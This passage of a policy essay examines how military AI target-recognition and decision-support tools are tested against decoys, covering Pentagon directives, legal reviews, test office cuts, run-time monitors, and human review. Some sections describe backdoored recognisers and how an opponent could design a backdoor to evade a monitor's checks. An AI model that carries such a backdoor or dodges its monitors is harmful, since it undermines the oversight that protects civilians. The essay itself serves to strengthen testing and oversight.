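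A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing. He also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to foreign bases (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An adversary trying to cause such an incident would want the system to raise false alarms, which a test that counts only missed launchers would not measure.

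Congress may limit how far the Pentagon can revise its own rules. The Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a provision in the Senate's defence bill would write the 2023 directive into law. A critic quoted in the article points out that the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without Congress's approval.

### Software that only nominates targets

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System carries no warhead. It recommends targets to a person, who can order an attack with any of several weapons. If it is therefore not a weapon system, the directive covers a missile used in the attack but not the software that proposed the target.

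The directive can also be read the opposite way, because its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets, rank them and point them out to an operator. If an army builds a recogniser into a particular missile battery, it is hard to argue that the recogniser is separate from the weapon. The case for this reading gets weaker as the software serves more weapons, although a mistake in the software can then do more damage.

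Legislators seem to think such tools now fall outside the directive. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

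Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the debate about fully autonomous weapons has distracted people from decision-support tools, which companies and armies deploy "without transparent testing". Developers may have tested these tools against decoys without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot tell. If the directive does not cover a tool, it does not require developers to test that tool against decoys.

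### The two guidebooks

The Pentagon published two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025, but neither is mandatory. The February guidebook, on AI-enabled systems, describes its contents as "consensus-based guidance". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, states that it "is not a directive".

Because it is impossible to test everything, the Department of Defense's February guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, when they can still influence the data and the requirements. It also recommends mathematical proofs to complement physical tests. The certified patch defence shows why such proofs are appealing, but also that they may cover little of a real deception.

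The September guidebook lists adversarial testing among its recommended methods and covers it in a short section. Others cover stand-in platforms, searches for the limits of a system's performance, and testing after an army has accepted a system. The guidebook also warns that it is unknown how AI components with hidden workings will perform in untested situations.

However, the September guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". The February guidebook covers AI components more generally, so it is the better guide for a recogniser that only nominates targets. The guidebook itself does not require programme managers to follow its advice. The manager of an autonomous weapon programme could also skip the guidebooks' methods, but would still have to meet the directive's requirement for realistic tests against an adaptive opponent.

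### British policy and the law of war

Britain's main policy, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, governs AI across defence, not only in weapons, so it covers tools that nominate targets. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 ethical principles require AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and call for continued testing as systems change or move to new settings. The principles set no pass mark, so British officials also have to decide how much evidence of resistance to deception is enough.

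The law of war adds duties that don't depend on how an army classifies its software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before use.

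Article 36 does not require a deception test, but a reviewer practically needs one. A review based only on undisguised vehicles could approve a weapon that cannot tell launchers from lorries once the opponent disguises them. The article does not make clear whether decision-support software is a "means or method of warfare", so a government could review the missile but not the recognition software.

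Article 57 applies to every attack. It requires those who plan an attack to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Test results affect what these duties require in practice, but they help only if commanders receive them. For example, a commander who knows that the recogniser confused covered lorries with launchers in a trial has good reason to order a second look at anything under a cover.

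### Can the Pentagon carry out the tests?

Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing. The office oversees standards for realistic tests, approves plans for the largest programmes and sets rules for collecting data after a weapon enters service. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He argued that the cuts would remove duplicated work. The services do most of the testing, so the number of tests need not fall by half, but fewer independent staff remain to check whether a service's decoys were too easy to recognise.

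Realistic stand-ins are also scarce, and extra flights cannot make up for a lack of variety. Suppose a range has three decoy designs and the recogniser rejects all three on every pass. Even if these designs were a random sample of those the opponent might use, the 95% upper bound on the share of designs that would fool the recogniser is:

1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%

More passes over the same three decoys would not change this bound, but testing 20 designs with no failures would lower it to 14%. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from adding a fourth decoy design than from flying for another month.

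The test office is also working on models of threats that use AI. These could help test systems against opponents that change their behaviour during an attack, such as a group of drones that moves its decoys towards whichever radar responds to them. A recorded attack cannot react to the defence. But testers need to check such a model against real behaviour, as they would any other simulator, and for an enemy's unreleased software they may have no real behaviour to compare it with.

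### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor watches a system during use and reacts if something appears to be wrong. The monitor is usually simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, unlike the complex component it supervises. For example, if a drone's navigation software is about to fly the drone out of its permitted area, the monitor can turn it back.

Monitoring works well when there is a clear limit to enforce. No such limit separates correct labels from wrong ones, so a monitor for a recogniser has to rely on clues. The image may look unlike the training data, the label may change from frame to frame, or an object labelled as a launcher may move faster than any launcher can. A good decoy may give none of these clues, and a monitor that uses the same camera as the recogniser may also be deceived.

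If p is the share of cases in which the deception succeeds and m is the share of those that the monitor notices, then:

Unnoticed failures = p × (1 − m)

With p at 20% and m at 70%, unnoticed failures fall to 6%. Testers have to measure m on deceptive inputs, because a monitor that flags 70% of failures in fog may flag far fewer of those caused by decoys. They also have to count false alarms. If the monitor flags 2% of 10,000 normal detections a day, analysts will get 200 false alarms daily and may start to ignore them.

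The National Academies propose simulating a backdoor failure and testing whether the monitor detects it, which avoids the search for the trigger. Testers could, for example, let the recogniser identify a launcher correctly, then have the software change the label to "civilian lorry" before passing it on. If the monitor detects 150 of 200 such changes, m is 75% for failures of that kind. Testers should also record the delay, since a warning after half an hour is little use against a launcher that moves every twenty minutes.

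The simulated failure has to be convincing, and a label that flips in the middle of a pass is easier to notice than one that is wrong from the first frame. An opponent could also design a backdoor to avoid the monitor's checks, as a TrojAI team designed one to avoid trigger inversion, so failing the test is more conclusive than passing it.

### Independent sources, limits and fallback modes

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it becomes law, with an exemption for missile defence. The requirement could expose many errors, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent, since a person who watches the same drone video sees the same decoy. In Minab, the outdated database entry would have looked like confirmation from a non-AI source. A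 better check would establish where each piece of evidence came from, how old it is and whether one deception could have produced all of it.

Limits on where a system may strike and what it may target reduce the harm from mistakes, whatever their cause. Suppose a recogniser correctly identifies 80% of launchers and mistakes one civilian lorry in 30 for a launcher. In a district with 10 launchers and 3,000 lorries, it would nominate 8 launchers and 100 lorries. If the commander restricts it to a closed military area containing 6 of the launchers and 30 of the lorries, it would nominate about 5 launchers and one lorry. However, the restriction excludes the 4 launchers outside the area, and an opponent who works out the boundary will move the other 6 across it. The limit also fails if the opponent can falsify the drone's position.

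Department of Defense policy requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input from an operator. A fallback mode puts this into practice. For instance, a drone might hold fire if its camera and radar give conflicting readings, or return to base if the opponent has jammed its link.

An opponent may want the system to enter its fallback mode. A launcher crew only needs the drone not to attack, so a cover that confuses it is as useful to them as one that hides the launcher. Fallback modes therefore protect civilians better than they protect the mission. Testers should count how often an opponent can trigger these modes on purpose, especially in a defensive system, where holding fire could let a real missile through.

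### Retesting after an update

The directive requires further testing after any change to a weapon in service, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. It also requires tests of how quickly developers can reprogram the AI with new data. These requirements can conflict, because a quick update may be the best answer to a new decoy but leaves the army less time to find out what else has changed.

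Testers can save time by running the old and new versions on the same recordings and examining only the results that differ. Suppose that among 2,000 recorded vehicles, the new version corrects 60 of the old version's errors and makes 25 new ones. Its accuracy is 1.75 percentage points higher, but the army should not install it if 15 of the new errors are ambulances labeled as launchers.

Some field trials with new methods are still necessary, and the army should keep the old version ready to reinstall. The opponent's behaviour can make a retest necessary even if the system has not been updated, so the directive requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment as well as in the design.

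### Do people add independent judgement?

The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. In decision-support systems a person usually approves each one, and the Pentagon presents that person's judgement as the main strength of the arrangement. Its AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that Maven's engineers had studied how soldiers work and built tools that "amplify human judgment".

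Human reviewers are useful because they make different mistakes from recognisers. A computed pattern that makes a model label a launcher as a bus may look to an analyst like odd paint on a launcher. An analyst can recognise a water tanker even if the recogniser has no such class, and can learn about a new decoy from one message, without retraining. Analysts can also ask for an image from another angle, or question why a launcher is parked in an empty field.

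Human review does not help if the analyst sees the same false picture as the software, such as a dummy that matches a launcher in every available image. If a net hides a launcher from the software, the analyst may get no alert to question. Armies can reduce this problem by having people check a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing. If analysts check 1% of these images and a hidden launcher appears in 50 of them, there is about a 40% chance that someone will check at least one of those 50, though that person may still miss the launcher under the net.

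Reviewers may also trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) argues that decision-support systems can degrade human judgement in this way. Just Security warns that oversight could become a "procedural formality" and cites reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system often treated its recommendations as if a person had made them. These arguments and reports about particular systems don't measure how often reviewers notice a deception.

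The closest experimental evidence comes from people working with unreliable aids. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. When the automated aid failed to report an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong. The students were not trained analysts and nobody was trying to deceive them, so the percentages may not apply to analysts facing deception. But the experiment shows that people can overlook visible evidence that an automated aid is wrong.

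Time pressure contributed to a fatal error in March 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and shot the aircraft down, killing both men on board. No one had deliberately deceived the system, but an opponent who can imitate a threat at short notice puts a crew in the same position.

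AI can reduce the time available to review each target by producing more of them. GZERO put Maven's capacity at 5,000 targets a day. If 20 people divided those targets among themselves and each worked an eight-hour shift, they would have less than two minutes for each target. That may be enough time to notice a tanker, but not to wait for another satellite image.

Speed was also the subject of a hearing in Washington on 16 September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Their warning is consistent with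 older evidence on automation, but it does not include an error rate for current systems.

Training may help. Chinese officers practise overruling bad advice from software, which at least makes it acceptable to disagree with it. But an officer can pass such an exercise by rejecting all the advice, so instructors also need to include good advice and count how often officers reject it.

The same two counts can show whether a reviewer adds information. In the earlier example with 80 decoys, the recogniser nominated 18 real launchers and 24 decoys, so 43% of its nominations were real. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the decoys and 10% of the real launchers raises that share to 63%. A reviewer who rejects 20% of each also disagrees with the software quite often but adds no information, because the share stays at 43% and about four real launchers are lost.

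Testers can find out why analysts accept decoys by showing some of them the pictures without the recogniser's labels. If analysts reject many more decoys without the labels, they are deferring to the software, and training or a different screen design might help. If they accept the decoys either way, the decoys look real to them in the pictures, and they need another sensor or more time. Telling them to be more sceptical would mainly make them reject more real launchers.
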